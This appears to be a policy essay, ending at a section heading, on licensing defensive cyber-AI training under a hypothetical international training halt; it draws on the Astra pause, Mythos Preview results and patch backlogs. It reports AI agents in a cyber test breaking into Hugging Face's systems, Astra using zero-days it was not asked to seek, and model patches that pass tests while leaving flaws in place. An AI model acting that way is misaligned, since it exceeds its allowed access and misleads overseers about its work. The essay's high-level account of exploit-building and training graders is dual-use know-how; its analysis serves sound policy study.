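# Licensed exemptions for training defensive cyber AI during an international training halt

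## What would a training halt stop, and what would the exemption permit?

A training halt is an agreement between states to stop the training of AI models above a set size or a set level of ability. No such agreement is in force. Most people who want one fear that developers will build AI far more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control it. But a halt would also stop the training of models that search software for security flaws so that someone can repair them. Negotiators could write an exemption, a treaty provision that would permit this training despite the halt. However, a model that is good at finding flaws to repair would also be good at finding ways to break in.

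How much an exemption would have to permit depends on what the halt forbids, which depends on how developers make a model.

### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what it produces in response to an input. Training adjusts these numbers. In pre-training, usually the largest stage, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing and computer code, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For security work, the model might be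 given a program with a hidden flaw and scored on whether it finds an input that crashes the program.

Running a trained model, known as inference, does not change its parameters, so a halt on training would not stop the use of existing models, meaning those trained before the halt. A bank that checks its code with an existing model could continue to do so, and could improve the results with better instructions, better tools or more computing time per problem.

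Training and inference overlap. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model has to produce many attempts to be scored. In cyber training, those attempts are often live code that has to be run on real computers. A model can therefore do damage during training, before its developer decides whether to release it.

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. The totals are large, so people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 FLOP is a million billion billion calculations.

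### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. For example, a program might fail to check the length of a user's input and so let an outsider overwrite part of its memory. An exploit is a method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause harm, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it do not yet know about. Attackers value zero-days because no patch exists for them.

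Attackers and defenders both have to find software flaws. Defenders often write exploits too, to prove to maintainers that a flaw is real and worth fixing. Attackers and defenders differ mostly in what they do next, which happens after training is over.

### A halt set by training size

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) contains the nearest thing to a treaty text. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to prevent superintelligence until humanity can build it safely, which might take decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction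 of humanity". The paper includes cyberattacks among the lesser risks that a halt would also reduce.

The draft limits training by size, with a lower ceiling for post-training than for training a new model. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.

| Size of the run | Training a new model | Post-training, including any further training of an existing model |
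|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Before a training run starts, the state responsible must report it to the coalition's technical body and give that body's staff access to all the training code and data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model begins to show worrying abilities.

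These ceilings are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so training either one would have been illegal under the draft. The draft also bans unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

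The halt is meant to prevent dangerous abilities, but its limit is set in training operations because a developer can estimate those before a run begins. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that the halt has to come before they do. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police its use as well as further training, which is far more invasive.

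I think that argument is sound but incomplete, because size is a crude measure. A limit on size treats a run that teaches a model to read X-rays the same as an equally large run that teaches it to write exploits. The ability that a run of a given size can produce also grows over time. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so after three years at that rate a developer could match today's ability with about a twenty-seventh of the computation. For this reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods.

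Under the limits in the table, companies could still do a good deal of cyber defence work. They could run existing models as much as they liked, and could fine-tune them on security work using up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. Fine-tuning with between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would require approval, but not an exemption. Companies would need an exemption only for post-training existing models with more than 10^23 FLOP or training new models with more than 10^24 FLOP.

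Scher and colleagues consider whether better defences could make a halt unnecessary. They accept that defenders may eventually harden all critical computer systems, but they expect AI to be able to attack those systems before it has finished securing them.

### A halt set off by capability

The alternative is a capability trigger, which starts a halt when a model shows a particular measured ability, here offensive cyber ability. Evaluators test the model instead of counting operations. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a similar idea when it defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level.

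The nearest real case is a company's own rulebook, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must hold back its release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, so the rule applies to training as well as release.

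OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

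On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it was developing. The next day it announced a pause on all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, disclosed a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and cited both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) ties the two weeks to the break-in alone, and Condon's Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), dates the first pause to July. So this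 wider pause, the best-known part of the episode, was mainly a response to an accident. The Astra capability finding had a narrower effect, suspending the Astra work that fell short of the new security standard.

On 18 August the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still suspended, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

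OpenAI announced no exception for defensive work. It applied its strictest safeguards to Astra, cyber models and every other cyber-related workload, whatever the purpose. The first workloads to move to the new systems were for safety and alignment, the research on making models behave as their developers intend.

Defenders did get special treatment at release. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and decided to release it with its advanced cyber functions reserved for a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records the general release two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, most of which OpenAI declined to name. Wider access for defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI thus considered users' purposes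 when granting access, but it distinguished between training runs only by how secure they were.

Unlike a treaty, this case involved a single company that wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results and decided when to resume. It also shows that a capability trigger can stop little training. OpenAI restarted its large run four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical, because it had decided that its safeguards were good enough even though the ability remained. A treaty with a capability trigger would have to specify whether better safeguards end the halt, and who decides whether they are better.

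A defensive exemption is also harder to justify under a trigger based on cyber ability than under a size limit, because the exemption would license the same ability that set off the halt. Under the size limit in the MIRI draft, the main worry about a licensed cyber model would be capability spillover, meaning improvement in abilities the licence doesn't cover.

### Slowing down without a halt

The most prominent proposals of 2026 do not call for a halt. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He argued for it because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face break-in suggested what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He proposed three steps: companies would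 give outside evaluators access much like that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

In November, Amodei (2026) more bluntly called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. The essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve future ones. The government could also block a release or an internal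 training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes steps that Anthropic took on its own. The company delayed the pre-training of its next models by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment.

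In a model from the AI Futures Project, the six-week delay to pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland (2026), who reports the result in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers it a slight underestimate. He and his colleagues want a pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

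Amodei's scheme has no general ban, so a defensive cyber project would need no exemption. It would go through the same assessments as any other frontier project and could proceed unless the government blocked it. The waiting period, as he words it, would not stop a company from using a new model to find and fix flaws in software.

Governments have committed to less than a training halt. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) noted in August that no formal agreement to pause or slow AI existed. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist.

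### Four kinds of permission

If states agreed to a halt, they could allow defensive training in four ways, which differ in who must ask whom for permission.

The loosest option is an exclusion from scope, where the treaty's definitions don't cover the activity. The MIRI draft excludes training below 10^22 FLOP in this way. Developers don't have to apply for permission or report their training, and nobody can withdraw that freedom from one developer without changing the rules for everyone. If a treaty excluded "defensive cyber training" by name, each developer would in practice decide what counted as defensive.

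Under a standing exemption, the treaty permits a whole class of training that the halt would otherwise prohibit, as long as developers meet stated conditions. A developer might have to declare a run and keep records, but would not need approval before starting. Inspectors who doubted that a run qualified would have to show that it fell outside the class, probably after training had begun.

An individual licence shifts the burden to the applicant, who has to persuade a licensing body, the international organisation that grants, inspects and withdraws licences, to permit a particular run on particular conditions. The MIRI draft's approvals for mid-sized runs work much like this. For larger runs, the draft lets its technical body authorise exceptions for activities judged safe, though its examples do not include cyber defence.

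An emergency waiver briefly lifts the prohibition in response to a specific event, such as a wave of attacks on a zero-day in widely used software. The MIRI draft includes a power that could be used this way: the head of the technical body can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Thirty days might be enough to post-train an existing model on a new type of flaw, but would be of little use for building a new model from scratch.

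A treaty could combine these approaches by leaving existing models and small training runs outside its scope and requiring a licence for large runs. The choice of approach matters most for large runs, because only an individual licence requires an outside body to judge a developer's purpose before training starts.

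## What would defenders lose if no new models were trained?

An exemption for large training runs is worth its risks only if new models would give defenders something that existing ones cannot. Defenders would keep every model trained before the halt, so they would lose only what newer models would have added. Two episodes give a rough idea of how much that might be. In a 2025 competition, teams accomplished a lot with language models already on the market, and a new model that appeared in April 2026 was much better than earlier ones.

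### Getting more out of existing models

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether automated systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, which took place in August 2025. Seven of the original 42 teams each built a system that ran unattended for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models. The systems searched 53 projects based on real open-source software. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand so that the language models could not have seen them in training. A team earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch that removed it without breaking the program.

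According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports total spending of $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models. Each successful task cost about $152.

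Much of this came from engineering around the models. The teams combined them with fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on many altered inputs until one crashes it. Most teams ran the two methods side by side and passed promising inputs from one to the other. Trail of Bits, a small security company, came second while deliberately avoiding the most advanced reasoning models. Its engineers thought mid-range models would be good enough if people first broke the problem into small, well-defined steps. A training halt would not restrict this kind of engineering.

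The teams found 37% of the planted flaws in the 2024 semifinal and 86% in the final. Better tools may explain part of the rise, but commercial models also improved during that year and the organisers changed the rules, so the rise can't show how much tools alone achieve. The planted flaws were also easier targets than most real ones, because the organisers supplied ready-made entry points for testing each program. DARPA then paid the finalists to look for flaws in important open-source software, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 by March 2026.

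### What a newly trained model added

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had not trained specifically for security work. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they tested it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its suspicions, and wrote a report with a working demonstration. Many copies ran in parallel on different files, starting with those most likely to contain vulnerabilities. A final copy filtered out trivial reports.

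The researchers ran this procedure a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. They found several dozen flaws, the worst of which was 27 years old and let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine reachable over the network. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library that security researchers had fuzzed for years, cost about $10,000 and exposed more flaws, including one that was 16 years old.

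Anthropic gave some of the same tests to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the results offer the best available comparison between an existing model and a newly trained one. The first row of the table, from *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, covers CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities. The other rows come from Carlini and colleagues.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
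|---|---|---|
| CyberGym score | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| Less serious crashes, from about 7,000 entry points into open-source software | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers of a program in the same test | 0 | 10 |
| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 | 181 |

Mythos Preview was moderately better than earlier models at finding flaws and vastly better at turning them into exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that its ability to write exploits was a main reason for keeping it from general release. On these figures, if a halt had begun in March 2026, attackers would have missed out on more than defenders would have.

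That reading may understate the defenders' loss, because CyberGym scores have little room left to rise. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best language models scored under 20% at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The difference between models can be much larger in real software, where earlier searches have removed the easy flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, gives the example of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

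### A flaw that nobody had to patch

The strongest example of what new training can do for defence involves mathematics rather than code. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that a team including researchers from the university and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica designed it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency, NIST.

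In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. The attack exploits a symmetry in the scheme's mathematics that earlier attacks had not used. The model worked for 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000 and halved HAWK's key strength, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each bit lost halves the attacker's work, so losing half the bits makes keys far easier to break. Anthropic published code that attacks HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme. The Hacker News (2026) put the code's expected running time at three hours and 42 minutes on one large server.

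HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Experts had studied the scheme for years without noticing the weakness. No product used HAWK yet, so nobody had to write or install a patch. If the flaw had come to light after HAWK became a standard, replacing it could have taken years. The episode doesn't show whether an older model with more time would have found the same attack.

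### The queue for repairs

Most flaws are in software that people already use. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Within about a month, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported flaws to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

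On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for its own open-source work up to 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

A critical review by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found fewer repairs. Garrity counted only 217 findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's figure of 629 is higher because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The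 same article notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that both counts understate what Glasswing has achieved because the ledger leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

Even on Anthropic's count, though, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The backlog is also growing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in early September. So maintainers patched about 208 more over the next eight weeks, while Anthropic sent them nearly 2,800 new reports. Maintainers will still patch some of the newly reported flaws, because the usual disclosure period is 90 days.

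Human labor limits how quickly flaws can be both confirmed and fixed. Anthropic depends on outside firms to check findings before it reports them, and its May report said that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In October it began offering reports without human review to projects that wanted them. The results were poor at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the first 34 reports they assessed or published, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to decide on nine. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with serious reports, and acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed.

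AI can write patches too, but less reliably than the DARPA results suggest. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models from 2026 to repair six serious and complicated flaws, varying the instructions and the help available. The models seldom closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked only some routes, or added code that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, but they suggest that existing models lack an ability defenders badly need. An applicant for a training licence would therefore have a better case for a model that repairs software than for one that finds more flaws.

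### When finding more flaws helps

Suppose a project's maintainers can repair ten flaws a month and receive thirty valid reports. The backlog grows by twenty a month. A better model that doubles the reports to sixty would not increase the number of repairs. It would help only if some of the new reports described worse flaws than those already in the queue, and if the maintainers could identify them. This is currently hard. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

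A longer queue is also dangerous because other people may find the same flaw while it waits, and the ledger already contains 1,654 duplicates. Publishing a patch also exposes anyone who doesn't install it quickly, because attackers can study the change to work out what it repaired. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview public information about known flaws in Linux, and in one case it produced an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, in under a day and for less than $2,000.

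VulnCheck tracked 442 public vulnerability records that credit Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of the vulnerabilities. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number could also be low because maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them.

Finding vulnerabilities helps most when the finder controls the code. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software, where they didn't have to convince a volunteer that the flaw was real or wait for a disclosure period to end. Discovery also helps before release, as with HAWK, and when someone carefully checks each report before sending it. KIberblick's own small scanning project has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, each with a reproducible demonstration, and the maintainers have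 fixed 80% of them. For much open-source software, paying more people to check reports and write patches would currently do more good than a better model.

### Arguments for new training

Programmers write new code every day, much of it now with AI, and new technologies bring new kinds of flaw. A model from before the halt will not have trained on any of this, but it can still examine new code, because the user supplies the code as input and can add documentation. Carlini and colleagues also observe that there are a limited number of vulnerability classes, and that most human attackers reuse known ones. An old model would struggle mainly with entirely unfamiliar technology, such as a new programming language or a new type of chip.

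Defenders would also be worse off as existing models' knowledge went out of date, but keeping a model current takes little computation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Suppose a company fine-tuned a model of 100 billion parameters on all 93,450 vulnerability records that VulnCheck counted for 2026 up to early November, with 20,000 tokens of code and explanation for each. The run would take about 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of what the MIRI draft would allow without approval. Fine-tuning a model ten times larger would need approval, but still no exemption. This kind of fine-tuning would teach the model about recent flaws, but it would not produce a jump in skill like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

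The most serious argument is that some developers might not stop training. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that the best models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in this field. If a halt bound the leading companies but not open-weight developers, and those developers kept up their pace, attackers would have tools as good as the defenders' best within about half a year, and better ones after that. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years.

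If the halt did bind everyone, however, the same estimate implies that open-weight models would stay six or seven months behind the best closed models for as long as it lasted. Defenders with access to those closed models would keep a lead that would otherwise run out, as long as nobody stole the models and their owners let enough defenders use them. In its May report, Anthropic expected many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, which a binding halt would prevent.

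### Can existing models make up the difference?

Most defenders can also get much more from the models they already have. They can run a model more often, split the work better, and combine it with fuzzing and other tools, as the DARPA finalists did. Carlini and colleagues found high- and critical-severity flaws almost everywhere they looked with Opus 4.6, and they think many organisations that haven't yet used language models this way could find hundreds.

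More computing time may not make up for a weaker model, however. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced about ninety times as many working exploits as Opus 4.6. Trying ninety times as often with the older model would close that gap only if luck alone separated successful attempts from failures. Some exploits need a chain of steps that a weaker model may never complete, in which case extra attempts waste money. Attackers can also buy computing time and build better tools, so a halt on training would slow their progress without stopping it.

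The effect of a halt on defenders therefore depends largely on whether they can catch up with attackers while no new models are trained. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, which people once feared would help attackers but are now a standard defensive tool. They expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run, but only after a "fraught" transition in which attackers could gain more than defenders if AI companies release their models carelessly. Anthropic concluded that defenders should get the strongest models first. The same forecast could also support a halt, which would give defenders time to catch up before stronger models arrive.

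The repair figures favour a halt, at least for software that volunteers maintain. Each stronger model finds more flaws before maintainers have fixed the ones found by the last, and gives attackers a new method once it spreads. If training stopped, defenders could work through the backlog while the attackers' models stayed as they were. But attackers would keep the abilities they already have. Hospitals running old equipment that nobody patches would be no safer after a ten-year halt, and might be worse off if attackers kept improving their tools.

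### When the loss would be large

Defenders would lose little under a halt that every major developer obeyed, if they had access to the strongest existing models and fixing flaws remained slower than finding them. The loss would also depend on when the halt began. A halt in March 2026 would have left defenders with models like Opus 4.6, and the weakness in HAWK might have gone unnoticed until after the scheme was in use. If the halt began in December, defenders would have Mythos Preview and Astra, whose findings would take them years to work through at the present pace.

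Defenders would lose a lot if a capable state trained in secret, or if open-weight developers outside the agreement kept training new models. Attackers' models would then improve while defenders' models did not, and better tools could make up for that only for a time. The case for a licence would also be stronger if existing models repeatedly missed a new class of flaw, particularly one that affected something as widely used as a digital signature standard.

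Faster repair would also make new training far more useful to defenders than it is now. If governments paid for enough maintainers, or existing models became good enough at writing patches with human supervision, the backlog of confirmed flaws would shrink and discovery would again limit how secure software could become. A licensing body could watch for this by tracking how many confirmed flaws are waiting for a patch, and for how long.

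## Can a model be trained to defend but not to attack?

A licence for defensive training would be easy to justify if developers could train a model that could repair software but not break into it. They can do this for some narrow jobs. But attackers and defenders start with the same work, and the strongest general models have become good at both attack and defence.

### Following one flaw from code to patch

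Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to find, for example, a memory-safety bug in the video library FFmpeg. Such a bug lets a program read or write memory it should not access.

The work starts with reading code. FFmpeg, for example, decodes each video frame in pieces called slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. One number in the table means "no slice yet", but nothing stopped the count of slices from reaching that number. If it did, the decoder would mistake an empty entry for a real part of the picture and write outside its own memory. Someone who noticed this while reading the code could suspect a bug and test for it.

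The next step is to produce a triggering input, which security researchers call a proof of concept. Here it is a video with enough slices to cause the mix-up. Researchers run the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program and reports the error as soon as the program touches the wrong memory. These reports are very reliable. All 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 found this way and Anthropic sent to Mozilla were real.

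Someone then has to judge how serious the flaw is. An attacker could use this one to write only a few stray bytes, so Carlini and colleagues rated it below critical and thought an exploit would be hard to build. A programmer could repair it by, for example, limiting the number of slices. To test the repair, the programmer would replay the video that caused the crash, check that ordinary videos still play, and look for other files that trigger the same flaw.

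Reading the code is not always enough to judge how severe a flaw is. Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, that the researchers might have dismissed because a standard protection appeared to block any attack. The model's exploit showed that the protection didn't apply to that piece of code and that an outsider could take full control of the server. The researchers had asked for exploits so that they could report the worst flaws first, but an attacker could have made the same request.

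| Step | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Read code and suspect a flaw | Needed | Needed |
| Produce a triggering input | Proves the flaw is real | Gives a starting point for an exploit |
| Judge severity | Decides what to repair first | Decides which flaw is worth the effort |
| Build an exploit | Sometimes needed, to settle severity or test a patch | Usually the aim |
| Write a patch | The aim | None, but other people's patches are useful to read |
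| Test the patch | Needed | Can reveal a way around it |

Patches are useful to attackers because a newly added check usually reveals what was missing. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux flaws that had already been patched. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for them succeeded. So even a model that only wrote patches would help attackers somewhat until users installed the patches.

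### What a triggering input is worth to an attacker

How useful a triggering input is to an attacker depends on what the input does. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) rates triggering inputs from one to four. A level-one input only shows that the flaw exists, for example by causing a crash. A level-two input gives an attacker limited control, and a level-three input gives a powerful, reusable capability, such as writing anywhere in memory. A level-four input already does the damage, or would after a trivial change.

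The researchers then asked two open-weight models to build exploits, with and without a working triggering input. At level four, the input raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27, and MiMo V2.6 Pro's from 21 to 26. At level three, DeepSeek's rose from 14 to 17 out of 24, and MiMo's from 11 to 18. Level-one inputs led to no successful exploits. A rule that treated every triggering input as a weapon would therefore block a lot of harmless work.

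Separating harmless inputs from dangerous ones is harder. Three security experts rated each input, and any two of them gave the same score only 52.5% of the time. They agreed 82.4% of the time on whether an input belonged in the lower or upper half of the scale.

A triggering input is also more useful to someone who already knows how to write exploits. ExploitGym, an academic test of 898 known flaws, provides the triggering input for each flaw, and the model must then gain control of the program. With a limit of two hours per task, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 and Mythos Preview on 157, according to Cheng and colleagues. The test's designers think only 60% to 70% of the flaws can be used to gain control.

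### How training rewards the work

Reinforcement learning needs a grader that can score huge numbers of attempts without human help. Security work suits this kind of training because a computer can check many of the results. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on the model family that includes MiMo V2.6 Pro, describes training tasks that each use a real program with a known flaw. The model gets the source code and a runnable copy of the program, and must construct an input that triggers that flaw.

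The grader rewards a crash only if it matches the sanitizer's original report in both the type of error and the place in the code where it happened, because a complicated program can crash in dozens of ways. The developers rejected a language model as judge because it gave different verdicts on the same input. OSS-Fuzz, a project that fuzzes open-source software, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed flaws to practise on.

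A company could truthfully describe this training as practice in proving that flaws are real, but MiMo's developers call this a "foundational offensive-security skill" that underlies exploit development.

A developer can use the same programs to teach a model either exploit-writing or repair by changing the grader. The developer can teach exploit-writing by hiding a secret in the target system and rewarding the model for retrieving it, or teach repair by rewarding a patch that stops the triggering input from working and leaves the program's normal functions intact. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a company that trains models for both attack and defence. The company's system attacks deliberately vulnerable applications and turns each confirmed success into two training examples, one for the attack model and one for the defence model. Both models start from the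 same open model with 80 billion parameters.

### Whether the skills rise together

Models' scores on finding, exploiting and patching flaws have not always risen together, as they would if the three were one ability. In March 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Its near-total failure in the Firefox exploit test, where Mythos Preview later did very well, supports this.

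Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding flaws and writing exploits as separate skills. The group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the previous trend. It found no clear evidence of a similar jump in finding flaws. Companies recorded far more flaws after the model appeared, but they were also spending far more on looking for them.

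Whether a model that finds flaws can also exploit them depends partly on what it is attacking. Tests that score the three skills separately don't rank them in a fixed order of difficulty. *BountyBench* (2025), which uses 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards, found that AI agents exploited and patched known flaws well but struggled to find new ones. EVMbench covers 120 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that the original study also concluded that discovery was the main bottleneck. The pattern in Firefox was the opposite, probably because browsers have layers of protection that an exploit must get through one by one.

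The strongest models now do well at every step. *PatchBench* (2026) reports a high patching score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, an older test, but questions whether the score reflects real skill. ExploitBench, which Cheng and colleagues also used, consists of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. All the models they tested could trigger the flaws, but few got much further.

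| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | Patch 300 known flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol: 97.3% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known flaws | Opus 4.6: 15; Mythos Preview: 157 |
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8 | Mythos Preview: full control on 21; Astra: perfect score |

Astra may have seen some of the ExploitBench flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra took control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two zero-days it hadn't been asked to look for. Working with experts, it also built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser when someone opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system. These results come from a version with fewer restrictions than the public one.

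### Rewarding only patches

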